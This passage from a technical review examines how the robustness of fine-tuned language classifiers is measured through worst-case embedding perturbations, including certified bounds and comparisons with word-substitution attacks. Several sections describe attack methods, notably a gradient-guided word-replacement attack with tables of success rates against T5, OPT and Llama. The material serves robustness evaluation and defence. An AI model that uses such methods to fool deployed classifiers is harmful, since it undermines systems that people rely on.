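These figures are only rough estimates, because the median increase and the median clean loss may come from different texts. The conversion would be exact if the margin fell by the same amount on every text. Texts with a larger clean loss would then have a larger loss increase, so both medians would come from the same text. Otherwise the error can be large. For example, if three texts have clean losses of 1, 2 and 4 and increases of 9, 1 and 2, all in units of 0.0001, both medians are 2. That gives a margin fall of 0.69, but the median of the three actual falls is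 0.41. An error of that size would be enough to reverse the order of PGD and FreeLB on MRPC. Someone with the models could settle the question by recording the margin at the worst point for every text.

Models in other comparisons of this kind are likely to differ in confidence too. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of image classifiers, reports that robust models tend to be significantly underconfident. The PGD models fit this pattern, with a higher median clean loss than the ordinary model on every task. FreeLB fits it on CoLA and MRPC but not on RTE. Raina and colleagues found that adversarial training can also make a text classifier overconfident, so a correction has to use each model's measured confidence rather than assume that robust models are underconfident.

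### What the filter removes

Requiring all models to be correct removes 18% of the RTE texts, 19% of the CoLA texts and 13% of the MRPC texts. The removed texts are probably not typical. When three versions of the same pre-trained model classify a text differently, it often lies close to a decision boundary for the ones that get it right. A model that was barely correct on such a text is therefore not tested on it, because another model got it wrong.

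Keeping only the texts that every model classifies correctly makes all the models look more robust than they are on the full set. It could also distort the ranking. Suppose model B is barely correct on twenty texts, and model A misclassifies all of them. The filter removes these texts, so neither A's errors nor B's fragility on them counts. If A instead classifies them correctly with a large margin, the texts stay in the set, and B's result gets worse although B has not changed.

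For the same reason, medians from different papers cannot be compared directly. Adding a fourth model to the comparison would remove more texts and could shift the medians of the first three. A later researcher who measures a median of 0.0002 on RTE can compare it with FreeLB's 0.0003 only if they use the same 227 texts and the same radii.

Some filtering is reasonable, since a rise in loss means something different on a text that the model already gets wrong. But accuracy on the full set then has to appear next to the robustness result, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises for any defence. Zhu and colleagues report the accuracy of the same models. Reporting ΔL_max over all the texts that each model gets right would also help. If the models rank the same on those texts as on the shared ones, the filter did not create the ranking.

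### Quantiles and paired differences

The mean is a poor replacement for the median because a handful of texts can dominate it, and it can still miss differences in robust accuracy. Two of Durgule's adversarially trained image classifiers had very different robust accuracies, but their mean losses at the end of the search were 0.388 and 0.440, a gap of about 12.5%. Means distinguish models better when the models differ more. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) measured the largest loss change around every test image, and both its mean and its standard deviation fell as the networks became more robust.

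Reporting several quantiles shows how much the loss increases for both typical and fragile texts. A sensible minimum would be the median, the 90th and the 95th percentile, along with the share of texts the model misclassifies at the worst point. High quantiles are less precise because few texts determine them. With 227 texts, a 95% confidence interval for the 95th percentile runs from roughly the 92nd to the 98th percentile of the sample, and the loss increase may differ greatly between those percentiles.

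A full histogram is better still, especially when the texts fall into groups. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) plots one for the local sensitivity of language models, which is how much a small change in the input can change the output. Safety fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity on unsafe requests and raised it on safe ones, so a single median over both groups could have shown no change.

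All the models see the same texts, so their loss increases can be compared text by text as well as by median. Suppose the increases on three texts are 1, 4 and 7 for model A and 2, 5 and 3 for model B. A has the higher median, 4 against 3, but the smaller increase on two of the three texts.

The simplest paired summary is the share of texts on which A's increase is smaller. If the models are equally robust, this share should be near one half. A two-sided sign test would reject equality at the 5% level if A had the smaller increase on at least 129 of the 227 texts (57%). The sign test ignores the size of the differences, so the median difference in margin should accompany it. Both models need the same radius on each text, which Zhu and colleagues' procedure provides.

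### Curves over the radius

A ranking of models at one radius may not hold at another. In the second-order approximation, the largest increase is at most ε‖G‖ + ½ε²λ. Suppose model A has a gradient norm of 1 and no curvature, while model B has a gradient norm of 0.5 and a curvature of 10, with its gradient along the direction of strongest curvature. At a radius of 0.05, the increase is 0.05 for A and 0.0375 for B, but at 0.2 it is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, with the ranking reversing at 0.1.

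Such crossings occur in practice. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested four image classifiers with different kinds of robust training. When each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range, the adversarially trained network had the lowest error, 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92%, while the lowest was 73%. Both limits are within the range that researchers normally use for these images. Risse and colleagues also found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one limit.

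Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the error against the radius, as Göpfert (2019) had proposed a year earlier in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. For ΔL_max, this would mean plotting the median and a high quantile at perhaps five radii, from well below to well above the training radius. A curve can also show whether a model has adapted to its training radius. On two datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the rate at which the error rose changed at about that radius.

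This matters for FreeLB because the comparison started just above the training radius and then reduced some radii by unpublished amounts. It matters even more for FreeLB's successors. According to *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), the later FreeLB++ uses ten ascent steps and a maximum norm of 1, compared with three steps and norms of 0.15 to 0.4 for FreeLB on these tasks. A test radius of 0.2 would therefore be far inside the training range of a FreeLB++ model, but could be at or beyond the edge of the range for a FreeLB model.

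*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* compares two language models at increasing levels of random noise, with 100 random subsamples of the data at each level. The gap between the models grew steadily with the noise, so a curve across noise levels shows a difference that would have looked small in a test at only the lowest level. Random noise doesn't find the largest loss increase, but the same design would work with a gradient search.

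### Several training runs per method

The robustness table published by Zhu and colleagues describes particular fine-tuned models, so it may not show how the training methods compare in general. Fine-tuning on small datasets varies from run to run. In their experiments, one of five PGD runs failed to converge on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task. The robustness table gives no spread over training runs.

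The PGD model on CoLA shows why that is a problem. Its median clean loss of 0.0436 is far from any other in the table. PGD training may generally lower confidence on this task, or this run may have been unusual. Finding out which would require more runs with different random seeds.

A few runs per method can be enough to detect a real difference. If two methods are equivalent and each has three runs, the chance that all three of one method's medians fall below all three of the other's is 1 in 20. With five runs each, the corresponding chance is 1 in 252. The unit of comparison has to be the trained model, because testing 850 texts makes the estimate for one model more precise but adds no information about how the next run would turn out.

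Five runs of each of the three methods, at 2,000 steps per text, would take about 43 million forward-backward passes for one set of radii. Requiring all fifteen models to be correct would exclude even more of the difficult texts, so that requirement would have to be dropped. One could instead compare two models at a time, using the texts that both classify correctly. The models are not hard to recreate, because the code that Zhu and colleagues released, *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, includes their versions of both FreeLB and PGD training.

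### Later uses of the measure

No later paper appears to have repeated this comparison with the same definition, filter and reference models. Elimadi's work on GPT-2 Small uses a similar definition, but it concerns text generation and limits the change to each token's embedding separately.

*Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023) is the closest later work on fine-tuned classifiers. Zhu and Rao used FreeLB and two related methods to train BERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. During training, they tracked the loss under a ten-step search in embedding space. That loss is the clean loss plus an estimate of ΔL_max, so it does not show how much each contributes.

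On the training texts, this loss fell close to zero within a few epochs. On test texts, it kept rising as training continued, for all three methods. Zhu and Rao conclude that the models memorise the perturbed training texts. They found the same kind of limit when they attacked the training texts again with longer searches. The loss rose sharply once the search had more than about ten steps, the number used in training.

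A fair comparison needs texts that no model has trained on, which Zhu and colleagues had, and a common rule for when to stop training. Otherwise, a method can look less robust only because its model trained for more epochs. Zhu and Rao's experiments with dropout give another reason to look at more than the loss. When they disabled 70% to 90% of units during training, the test loss under attack stopped rising over time, but accuracy under attack stayed low.

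*Robust CLIP* (2024) uses a similar measure, which needs no labels, to compare several ways of fine-tuning CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. For each of 500 images, a 100-step search looks for the small change that moves the fine-tuned model's vector furthest from the original model's vector for the clean image. The paper reports the shift on clean images separately, much as one should report the clean loss beside ΔL_max. Every model is compared with the same fixed target, so differences in confidence do not affect the result. But the vectors have to be comparable, so the measure does not suit models that have learned very different representations.

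*How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021) compares ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning by testing how much of BERT's knowledge of grammar the models retain and how well they perform when the words of each text are shuffled. Its adversarial training used a 20-step search. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, shuffling lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 81.2% for the ordinary model and from 96.5% to 72.6% for the adversarially trained one. Training the model to withstand small embedding perturbations had made it more sensitive to word order, and shuffling changes the input far more than those perturbations do.

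Researchers still train models with FreeLB, usually without measuring ΔL_max. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a logical reasoning competition, evaluated it by the competition's ranking score. A model trained with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as one trained with a consistency penalty that requires less computation, and the team did not use FreeLB to train its larger model because of the computing time.

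## Cheaper estimates and guaranteed upper bounds

A 2,000-step search takes a lot of computation and gives only a lower bound on ΔL_max. Estimates that need less computation can replace the search for some purposes. Certified upper bounds on ΔL_max are also available, but so far only for small models.

### The gradient norm at the clean input

The estimate that needs the least compute is ε‖G‖, which comes from the first-order expansion of the loss. It takes one forward and one backward pass per text, so the 1,432 texts that Zhu and colleagues compared would need 1,432 passes instead of 2.9 million.

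The estimate fails when the gradient changes a lot within the neighbourhood. In fine-tuned classifiers, the usual cause is the model's confidence, as in the linear example. For the ordinary RoBERTa model, the drops in margin estimated earlier were 0.76 on RTE and 1.86 on MRPC. Even if the margin fell linearly, drops of this size would make ε‖G‖ about a third too low on RTE and two-thirds too low on MRPC.

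This part of the error is easy to remove. With two labels, one can take the gradient of the margin m instead of the loss and convert the result:

ΔL_max ≈ ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖∇m‖)) − ln(1 + e^(−m))

The formula is exact for a linear classifier and still needs only one backward pass. It also avoids most of the rounding problems with very small losses.

Three problems remain. The margin itself can curve. After some kinds of adversarial training, the surface is so jagged that the gradient at X is nearly useless, which a large local-linearity gap γ would reveal. And if X is at a local peak of the margin, the gradient and the estimate are both zero, even if the margin falls sharply in every direction.

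The estimate ε‖G‖ is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the largest loss increase. One more forward pass, at X + εG/‖G‖, gives the actual increase at that point, which is a lower bound. For the earlier two-entry loss, the estimate is 0.316, the actual increase at that point is 0.366, and the true maximum is 0.641.

### How much random noise misses

Adding random noise to the embeddings needs no gradients at all, but it finds very little of the worst case. Suppose δ has norm ε and a random direction. To first order, the loss changes by

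⟨G, δ⟩ = ε‖G‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between δ and the gradient. Divide δ by ε to get a vector of length 1. Its d squared entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The same holds along any fixed direction, including that of G, so cos θ is typically about 1/√d.

For a text of 50 tokens with embeddings of width 1,024, d is 51,200 and √d is about 226. A random perturbation therefore typically changes the loss by 0.44% of the first-order worst case, and half the time it lowers the loss.

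Drawing more random directions hardly helps. The best of 2,000 reaches about 1.5% of the first-order worst case on average, and the best of a million reaches about 2.1%. The chance that a single draw reaches half of that worst case is less than one in 10^3,000.

Noise can still provide an estimate of the gradient norm. If each entry of δ is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ, the change in loss has a standard deviation of about σ‖G‖ when σ is small. Dividing the observed standard deviation by σ gives an estimate of ‖G‖, and multiplying that by ε gives the first-order estimate. Twenty draws determine the standard deviation to within about 16%. This method is useful for a model that accepts embeddings but returns no gradients. If gradients are available, one backward pass takes less compute and is more precise.

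Random noise also misses curvature. The second-order term averaged over random directions is ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian, whereas the worst case can reach ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue. If the loss curves strongly in only ten of 51,200 directions, the mean will be close to zero.

### Jacobian norms from random projections

The Jacobian J holds the derivative of every output with respect to every entry of X, with one row per output. Its Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how sensitive the outputs together are to small changes in X.

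Computing J takes one backward pass per output. That is trivial for two labels but not for a model that scores 50,000 possible next tokens. Random projections avoid it. Draw a vector v with one entry per output, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and run a single backward pass on the weighted sum v·f(X). The result is vᵀJ, and

‖J‖_F² = E[‖vᵀJ‖²] ≈ (1/n) × sum over i = 1, …, n of ‖v_iᵀJ‖²

The formula works because the products of different rows cancel on average. For example, a Jacobian with rows (3, 4) and (0, 1) has squared norm 25 + 1 = 26. The projection is ±(3, 5), with squared length 34, if the signs agree, and ±(3, 3), with squared length 18, if they differ. The average of these squared lengths is 26, which equals the squared norm.

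With n projections, the relative standard error of the estimated squared norm is at most √(2/n). 200 projections therefore always bring it to 10% or less, and far fewer are enough when many outputs react independently. The training method JacHess penalises norms of this kind.

The Jacobian norm has another weakness as a substitute for ΔL_max besides being local. It measures how much the outputs can change, including changes that don't affect the loss. For example, if both logits of a classifier have the gradient (3, 4), the norm is 7.07, but the margin does not change to first order because both logits change by the same amount.

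### Probability of failure and distorted distances

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, use a related method called RoMA to estimate how often a model fails near an input, rather than the largest loss increase there. For each sentence, they generate up to 1,000 variants and record the model's confidence in the runner-up label. They check whether these values follow a normal distribution, transform them if they don't, and use the fitted curve to calculate how often the runner-up would win.

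RoMA's test is described as one of embedding robustness, but its variants are real sentences. It replaces words with others that have similar vectors in Word2Vec, an older collection of word vectors separate from the tested model's own embeddings. Two BERT checkpoints fine-tuned on the film-review sentences of SST-2 kept the correct label on 97.18% and 96.60% of variants. Typing errors did more damage, lowering these figures to 94.61% and 93.84% in an exhaustive test of single-character replacements.

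On six small networks where an exact count was feasible, RoMA came within about one percentage point of the true share. This is good support for the statistics, although the normality test failed on 18% of sentences for one BERT checkpoint and 25% for the other. A bigger concern is that some word swaps may change the correct answer, because Word2Vec often gives opposites such as "good" and "bad" similar vectors.

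RoMA covers edits that someone could actually type, which ΔL_max does not, but RoMA can miss rare failures. A sentence with one harmful variant in 1,000 still scores 99.9%, even though an attacker needs only that variant.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, rank texts by how a model distorts the distances between them. They condense each text into one vector at the model's first layer and another at its last, and build a graph of neighbouring texts for each layer. The distance between two texts is the electrical resistance between them if every link in the graph were a resistor. For texts p and q, the distortion γ is the distance in the last-layer graph divided by the distance in the first-layer graph. A text's score is the average over its neighbours of

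γ³ + γ⁻³

An undistorted pair contributes 2. A pair contributes 8.125 if the model doubles the distance, and the same if it halves it.

SALMAN's ranking does pick out sensitive texts. After small edits to SST-2 sentences, BERT's output vectors for the 1% of texts with the lowest scores had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with the originals, compared with 0.871 for the 1% with the highest. Cheng and colleagues also compared SALMAN with a ranking by Jacobian sensitivity, using GPT-2 and another set of automatic edits. The gap in similarity between the texts ranked as robust and those ranked as fragile was 0.0209 for SALMAN and 0.0001 for the Jacobian on SST-2, and 0.0265 and 0.0149 respectively on MNLI, a task similar to RTE. So a derivative at one point can be a poor predictor of the effect of word edits, which move the embeddings much further than the radius of a small ball.

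SALMAN also detects collapse, where a model maps different texts to nearly the same output. ΔL_max misses this, since a model that ignores its input has a maximum loss increase of zero. But SALMAN's score doesn't use a label or a radius, and it depends on which other texts are in the dataset.

### Embedding noise in models that generate text

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the place where a written chain of reasoning becomes unreliable. One version of their method adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the embeddings of the question and the response, repeats this 20 times, and measures how much each generated token's log-probability varies. The other takes a single gradient step that changes every embedding entry by 0.0001 to lower the probability of the whole response, and records how far each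 token's log-probability drops. These drops are a one-step estimate, broken down by token, of the loss increase when the change to each entry is limited.

The researchers tested whether the highest-scoring 10% of sentences included the first wrong one in 300 faulty responses to mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, they included it in 45% of cases when scored with the gradient step and 40% with noise, compared with 27% for a method that perturbs the model's weights and 19% for plain token probability. The gradient step did better than noise even though its perturbation had only a tenth of the norm. It added 0.28 seconds to a response that took 12.79 seconds to generate, while the 20 noisy passes added 0.90 seconds.

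The method is much weaker at detecting factual errors, since a model can be stable but wrong. AUROC is the probability that a false claim gets a higher score than a true one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In biographies written by three models, the method's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, while a method that compares several sampled answers reached 0.78 to 0.89.

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) try to detect stable errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. They treat the model's own answer as the label and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the last transformer block, both with and without noise added to the question's embeddings. The score is the norm of the clean gradient times one minus its cosine similarity with the noisy gradient. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the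 AUROC was 0.813, against 0.723 for the best of six other methods. Among answers that the model repeated consistently, it was 0.782 on one dataset, against 0.664 for the next best method, but the lead on another dataset was only 0.766 to 0.761.

Liew and colleagues explain the result by curvature. They expect memorised errors to sit in sharp minima of the loss, where a small shift changes the gradient a lot. Their score correlates with the largest Hessian eigenvalue (0.855). The theory does not quite fit the formula, though, because their theorem assumes a clean gradient of zero, which would make the score zero too. On the trivia questions, the AUROC stayed between 0.797 and 0.813 as the noise rose from 0.001 to 1. A measure of local curvature should depend more on the scale of the noise, so much of the signal may come from the clean gradient norm alone.

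Gradients taken at the output layer gave an AUROC of only 0.745 on the same questions and 0.547 on another dataset, where gradients at the last block gave 0.774. Liew and colleagues attribute this to saturated probabilities. Saturation can't be the whole reason, because backpropagation carries the small factor it produces back to every earlier layer.

Neither method estimates a worst case. The reasoning study identifies a location within a text. The study of false answers scores how the weight gradient reacts, but that score does not directly measure how far the loss can rise.

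### Passing bounds through a transformer

A certified upper bound needs a proof that covers every point in the neighbourhood. The simplest approach, interval arithmetic, computes layer by layer an interval that contains every value each number in the network can take. This is fast but does not track how the numbers depend on each other. If two units both output x, with x between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −2 to 2.

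Linear relaxation keeps the dependence. It bounds each unit from above and below by linear functions of the input, so the two copies of x cancel. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, were the first to apply it to transformers. The bounds pass through the network as follows:

- **Linear layers** cause no loss. The method substitutes the layer's formula into the bound and collects the coefficients.
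- **Activation functions** need two straight lines that enclose the curve. ReLU replaces negative numbers by 0. If its input x lies between −1 and 3, the output is at most 0.75(x + 1) and at least x. For an upper bound, units with positive coefficients use the upper line and units with negative coefficients the lower one.
- **At the input**, what remains is a single linear function w·X + b. Within a Euclidean radius ε it can rise or fall by at most ε‖w‖.

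Applied to the logit margin, this gives a proven minimum m_low. With two labels, the ceiling on the maximum loss increase follows directly:

ΔL_max ≤ ln(1 + e^(−m_low)) − clean loss

### Why attention loosens the bounds

An attention layer multiplies each token's query vector by the key vectors of other tokens to obtain scores. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Both factors in these products vary with the input, so no plane fits a product closely. For example, if x and y each lie between −1 and 1, a valid upper plane for xy is x − y + 1, which equals 1 at the centre, where the product is 0. A score in GPT-2 Small adds up 64 such products, each with its own gap, and the resulting looser bounds widen the intervals for the next layer.

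*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that bounding one operation at a time unavoidably makes the overall bound too large. For example, if a perturbation (a, b) has norm at most ε, then a² + b² cannot exceed ε². Separate bounds allow ε² for each term and 2ε² in total, as if the whole perturbation could go in both directions at once. For the variance inside layer normalisation, the same effect makes the second-order term in the bound 767 times too large at GPT-2 Small's width of 768. For the second-order part of whole GPT-2 blocks, the median predicted excess was a factor of 140.

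Better choices of planes recover some of the loss. The product xy has a second upper plane, −x + y + 1 in the example, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, choose the weights either by a simple rule or by gradient-based optimisation, which searches for the weights that give the highest proven margin.

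Others have tightened the bounds on the softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reports that new linear bounds certified more cases than the older ones, including for a text classifier with perturbed embeddings. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, derive the tightest possible bound when only the interval of each score is known, and test it on small image models. The gains for text may be modest. Liu and colleagues found that, on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, the 2023 softmax bounds raised the proven margin by 1.2% on average, their own planes raised it by 0.5%, and both together raised it by 1.6%.

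### Model sizes and radii reached by 2026

Among whole text classifiers, Liu and colleagues certified transformers with one to six layers of width 512, and TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. With six layers, their optimised planes certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method, and the simple rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large. On SST-2-type sentences, the optimised planes took 974 seconds per task, compared with 13 for the simple rule and 11 for Shi and colleagues' method.

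These results cover much smaller models and more limited perturbations than those used with ΔL_max. Zhu and colleagues let every token's embedding change in RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers of width 1,024. Liu and colleagues use models with one to six layers, perturb one word at a time, and limit the sum of the absolute changes to the entries of its embedding. At width 512, a certificate for a limit of ε on that sum guarantees a Euclidean radius of only ε/22.6. Their models also use a normalisation that leaves out the variance, which removes one of the hardest operations to bound.

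Ataei's bounds are tighter but cover a single attention head of GPT-2 Small. They treat all the head's operations as one optimisation problem, a conic program. The table gives the distance between each ceiling and the highest output a search found, as a multiple of the range over which the perturbation can move the output. Each of five tokens could move by the stated share of its norm:

| Radius | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Conic program |
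|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 0.098 |

The interval bounds are useless even at the smallest radius, and linear relaxation becomes useless at a radius of 1%, where its excess is twice the entire range. The conic program took a median of 22 seconds for one head and one text, compared with 0.02 seconds or less for linear relaxation, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads.

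### Enclosing the true value

A search and a certificate for the same neighbourhood enclose ΔL_max from both sides. Suppose a text has a clean margin of 5 and so a clean loss of 0.0067. A search finds a perturbation that lowers the margin to 4, and a certificate proves that it never falls below 3.5. The loss at those margins is 0.0181 and 0.0298, so

0.0114 ≤ ΔL_max ≤ 0.0230

The certificate also proves that the label cannot change, which no search could do.

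Enclosures make comparisons between models much more reliable. If model A's guaranteed upper bound is below the loss increase that a search found for model B, then A is more robust on that text at that radius, even if the search on B stopped too early. If the two ranges overlap, the comparison is inconclusive.

A wide gap between the searched value and the certified upper bound can come from a weak search or a loose certificate. Splitting the neighbourhood into parts and certifying each one helps to tell which. Ataei did this for GPT-2's heads on one text, at a radius of 1%, and reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. Only the upper bound changed, so the removed part of the gap came from looseness in the certificate.

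When the token that produces the query stays fixed, the exact worst case for an attention head can be computed, so Ataei could check the search against it. Gradient searches from several starting points matched the exact worst case almost perfectly in all 2,880 cases tested at the fifth token. This is the strongest evidence here that searching works, though a single head with a fixed query is a much easier problem than a 24-layer network.

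The upper bound also needs checking, because optimisation software stops at an approximate answer, which can lie slightly below the true maximum and so not be an upper bound at all. In a preliminary run on small artificial heads, Ataei found 230 such errors in 60,154 problems, the largest about 0.0007. An error of that size would matter on RTE, where the median loss increase is 0.0005. Computing a bound that stays valid for any approximate solution, and adding an allowance for rounding, avoids this problem.

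## What the measure says about resistance to adversarial text

An attacker who can only type succeeds when some real text makes the model give a wrong answer. The maximum loss increase, ΔL_max, usually comes from an embedding perturbation that corresponds to no text, and a higher loss doesn't always change the predicted label. A model may therefore have a small ΔL_max and still fail when one word changes, or have a large one and withstand every edit an attacker can make.

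### From a higher loss to a wrong label

With two labels, the model changes its answer when the probability of the correct label falls below one half. The loss at that point is −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or 0.693. For a correctly classified text with clean loss l, the worst perturbation flips the label if

l + ΔL_max > 0.693

This is the same as saying that the logit margin falls by more than its clean value.

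With k labels, where k is more than two, a loss between ln 2 and ln k can accompany either a correct or an incorrect prediction. Below ln 2, the correct label has more than half of the probability, so the model predicts it. Above ln k, the correct label has less than 1/k of the probability, so some other label must have more. The range between these bounds runs from 0.693 to 1.386 for a task with four labels and extends to 2.639 for one with 14.

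The size of the loss increase poorly predicts whether a text's label will flip, because flipping also depends heavily on the clean loss. A text with a clean loss of 0.0005 keeps its label even if the loss rises by 0.69, more than a thousandfold, while a text with a clean loss of 0.65 changes its label after a rise of only 0.05.

A small median is even weaker evidence of resistance, since the labels of nearly half the texts can flip without affecting it. For ordinary fine-tuning on RTE, Zhu and colleagues report a median of 0.00051 and a standard deviation of 1.51. These figures are consistent with a single flip, if the loss rose by about 23 on one of the 227 texts and hardly changed on the others, or with 113 flips, if it rose by about 3 on each of those texts. Neither extreme is likely, but the two published numbers don't narrow the range much. The share of flipped labels would answer the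 question directly, and it can be calculated from the logits that the search already computes at the worst point.

A mean has a similar weakness. Durgule's searches could change each pixel by up to 0.1 of its range, and the mean final losses of the two adversarially trained image classifiers, 0.388 and 0.440, stayed well below ln 2. But in a separate test with the same limit and three random starts, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.0% for one model and from 84.4% to 75.3% for the other. The attack flipped about 15% and 11%, respectively, of the images that the models had classified correctly. If Durgule lists the losses in the same order as the models, the model with the higher mean loss had fewer flips.

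Durgule draws a stronger contrast, between these similar losses and robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2%. But those accuracies are for a radius of 0.2, while the losses come from searches within a radius of 0.1. The contrast therefore shows that the loss at one radius can be a poor predictor of flips at twice that radius, but not that two models with similar mean losses can differ by 60 points in robust accuracy at the same radius.

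### Whether the neighbourhood contains any real edits

Zhu and colleagues' claim that their embedding adversary is "strictly stronger" than a text-based one holds only if the neighbourhood contains the edited text. If it doesn't, ΔL_max does not bound the loss increase the edit can cause. An edit that adds tokens, such as inserting a word or replacing one with a word that splits into more tokens, falls outside the neighbourhood at any radius.

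For a relative radius, simple geometry shows how close two tokens must be. Suppose every embedding has norm r and the old and new tokens have cosine similarity c. The distance between them is r√(2(1 − c)), and the norm of a text with n tokens is r√n. One replacement therefore uses up this fraction of ‖X‖:

√(2(1 − c) / n)

At the radius of 1% of ‖X‖ that Zhu and colleagues used to check their search, a single replacement fits only if the similarity is extremely high:

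| Tokens in the text | Cosine similarity needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.9975 |
| 512 (BERT's maximum) | 0.974 |

If two near-synonyms have a similarity of 0.7, replacing one with the other stays within the ball only in texts of 6,000 tokens or more. At this radius, the claim fails for practically every text the model can process.

Absolute radii are harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues trained with radii from 0.15 to 0.6, depending on the task, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses the same range for its FreeLB baseline. Whether a ball of that size contains another token's embedding depends on the distances between embeddings in the model's table, which Zhu and colleagues don't give.

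*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a median distance of 0.106 between neighbouring tokens in its very small BERT model. This doesn't settle the question either, because it counts only the vector entry that differs most. The Euclidean distance could be much larger. With 128 entries per vector, for example, it could be anywhere from 0.106 to 1.2, a range that includes the radii of 0.15 to 0.6. RoBERTa's distances may also be quite different.

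Anyone with the model can calculate the share of tokens whose nearest neighbour lies within ε. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, few enough for a GPU to compare directly. This share would be useful to publish alongside ΔL_max, but it could overstate how many tokens have an acceptable synonym within ε, because the nearest token may be an unrelated word or one with the opposite meaning.

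A word-based attacker chooses directions less well than a gradient search but can move much further, and a rough calculation shows that the extra distance can matter more. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets attackers replace up to 30% of the words in news texts, with up to 50 candidates for each word. Suppose that each candidate has a similarity of 0.7 to the original, so that a replacement moves the embedding by 0.775r, and that the margin depends equally on all tokens and falls linearly.

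The worst perturbation within 1% of ‖X‖ then lowers the margin by 0.01 × n × r × g, where g is the norm of the margin's gradient for one token. The replacements lower it by 0.3 × n × 0.775r × a × g, where a is the cosine of the angle between a replacement's displacement and the most damaging direction. The replacements therefore do more damage when a exceeds 0.043. In 1,024 dimensions, the best of 50 random directions has a cosine of about 0.07, which gives 1.6 times the damage of the worst perturbation. If only 10% of words are replaced, the limit that Li and colleagues set for long film reviews, the replacements do about half the damage of the worst perturbation.

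The assumption of a constant slope is doubtful over such distances, so these numbers are only rough estimates. But they show why a model can have a small ΔL_max at this radius and still be easy to fool with adversarial text.

### Using the gradient to choose real words

The embedding gradient is still useful for finding damaging text. To first order, replacing a token's embedding v with v′ changes the loss by ⟨g_t, v′ − v⟩, where g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. An attacker can compute this estimate for many candidate words after a single backward pass.

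Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, based an attack on this idea. They fine-tuned three families of language model, T5, OPT and Llama, on five classification tasks. Their attack finds an influential word from the gradient, keeps only candidates whose embeddings are similar enough to the original, and picks the one whose displacement has the largest component along the gradient. It then recomputes the gradient for the changed text and repeats the process. These are the shares of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones, on film reviews (IMDB) and on MRPC:

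| Model | Parameters | IMDB | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| OPT | 125 million | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 13.0% | 11.9% |

On both tasks, the attack replaced 3% to 14% of the words on average. An attacker can therefore use gradients in embedding space to find real texts that change the model's answer, including on one of the tasks for which Zhu and colleagues measured ΔL_max. Model family made more difference than model size.

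The attack's success rates are probably not the highest possible, because the selection rule, as printed, uses the absolute value of the component along the gradient and so could also pick a word that lowers the loss. The rates also measure something other than ΔL_max, since the attack ignores the radius and considers only points that correspond to words. Testing whether the two agree would require running both on the same texts and models and checking whether the texts with the largest ΔL_max are also the ones the attack flips.

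### Embedding training against word substitution

If small embedding perturbations and word edits exploit the same weaknesses, training a model against the perturbations should also protect it against the edits. Researchers tested this on BERT in the early 2020s and got mixed results.

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two collections of film reviews: MR, which consists of short extracts, and IMDB. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with seven alternatives of three kinds. Some added automatically reworded texts to the training data, some trained on texts with adversarial word replacements, and two perturbed the embeddings. The models then faced four word-substitution attacks. The table gives average attack success, where lower is better, and accuracy on unmodified reviews:

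| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Texts translated to another language and back | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
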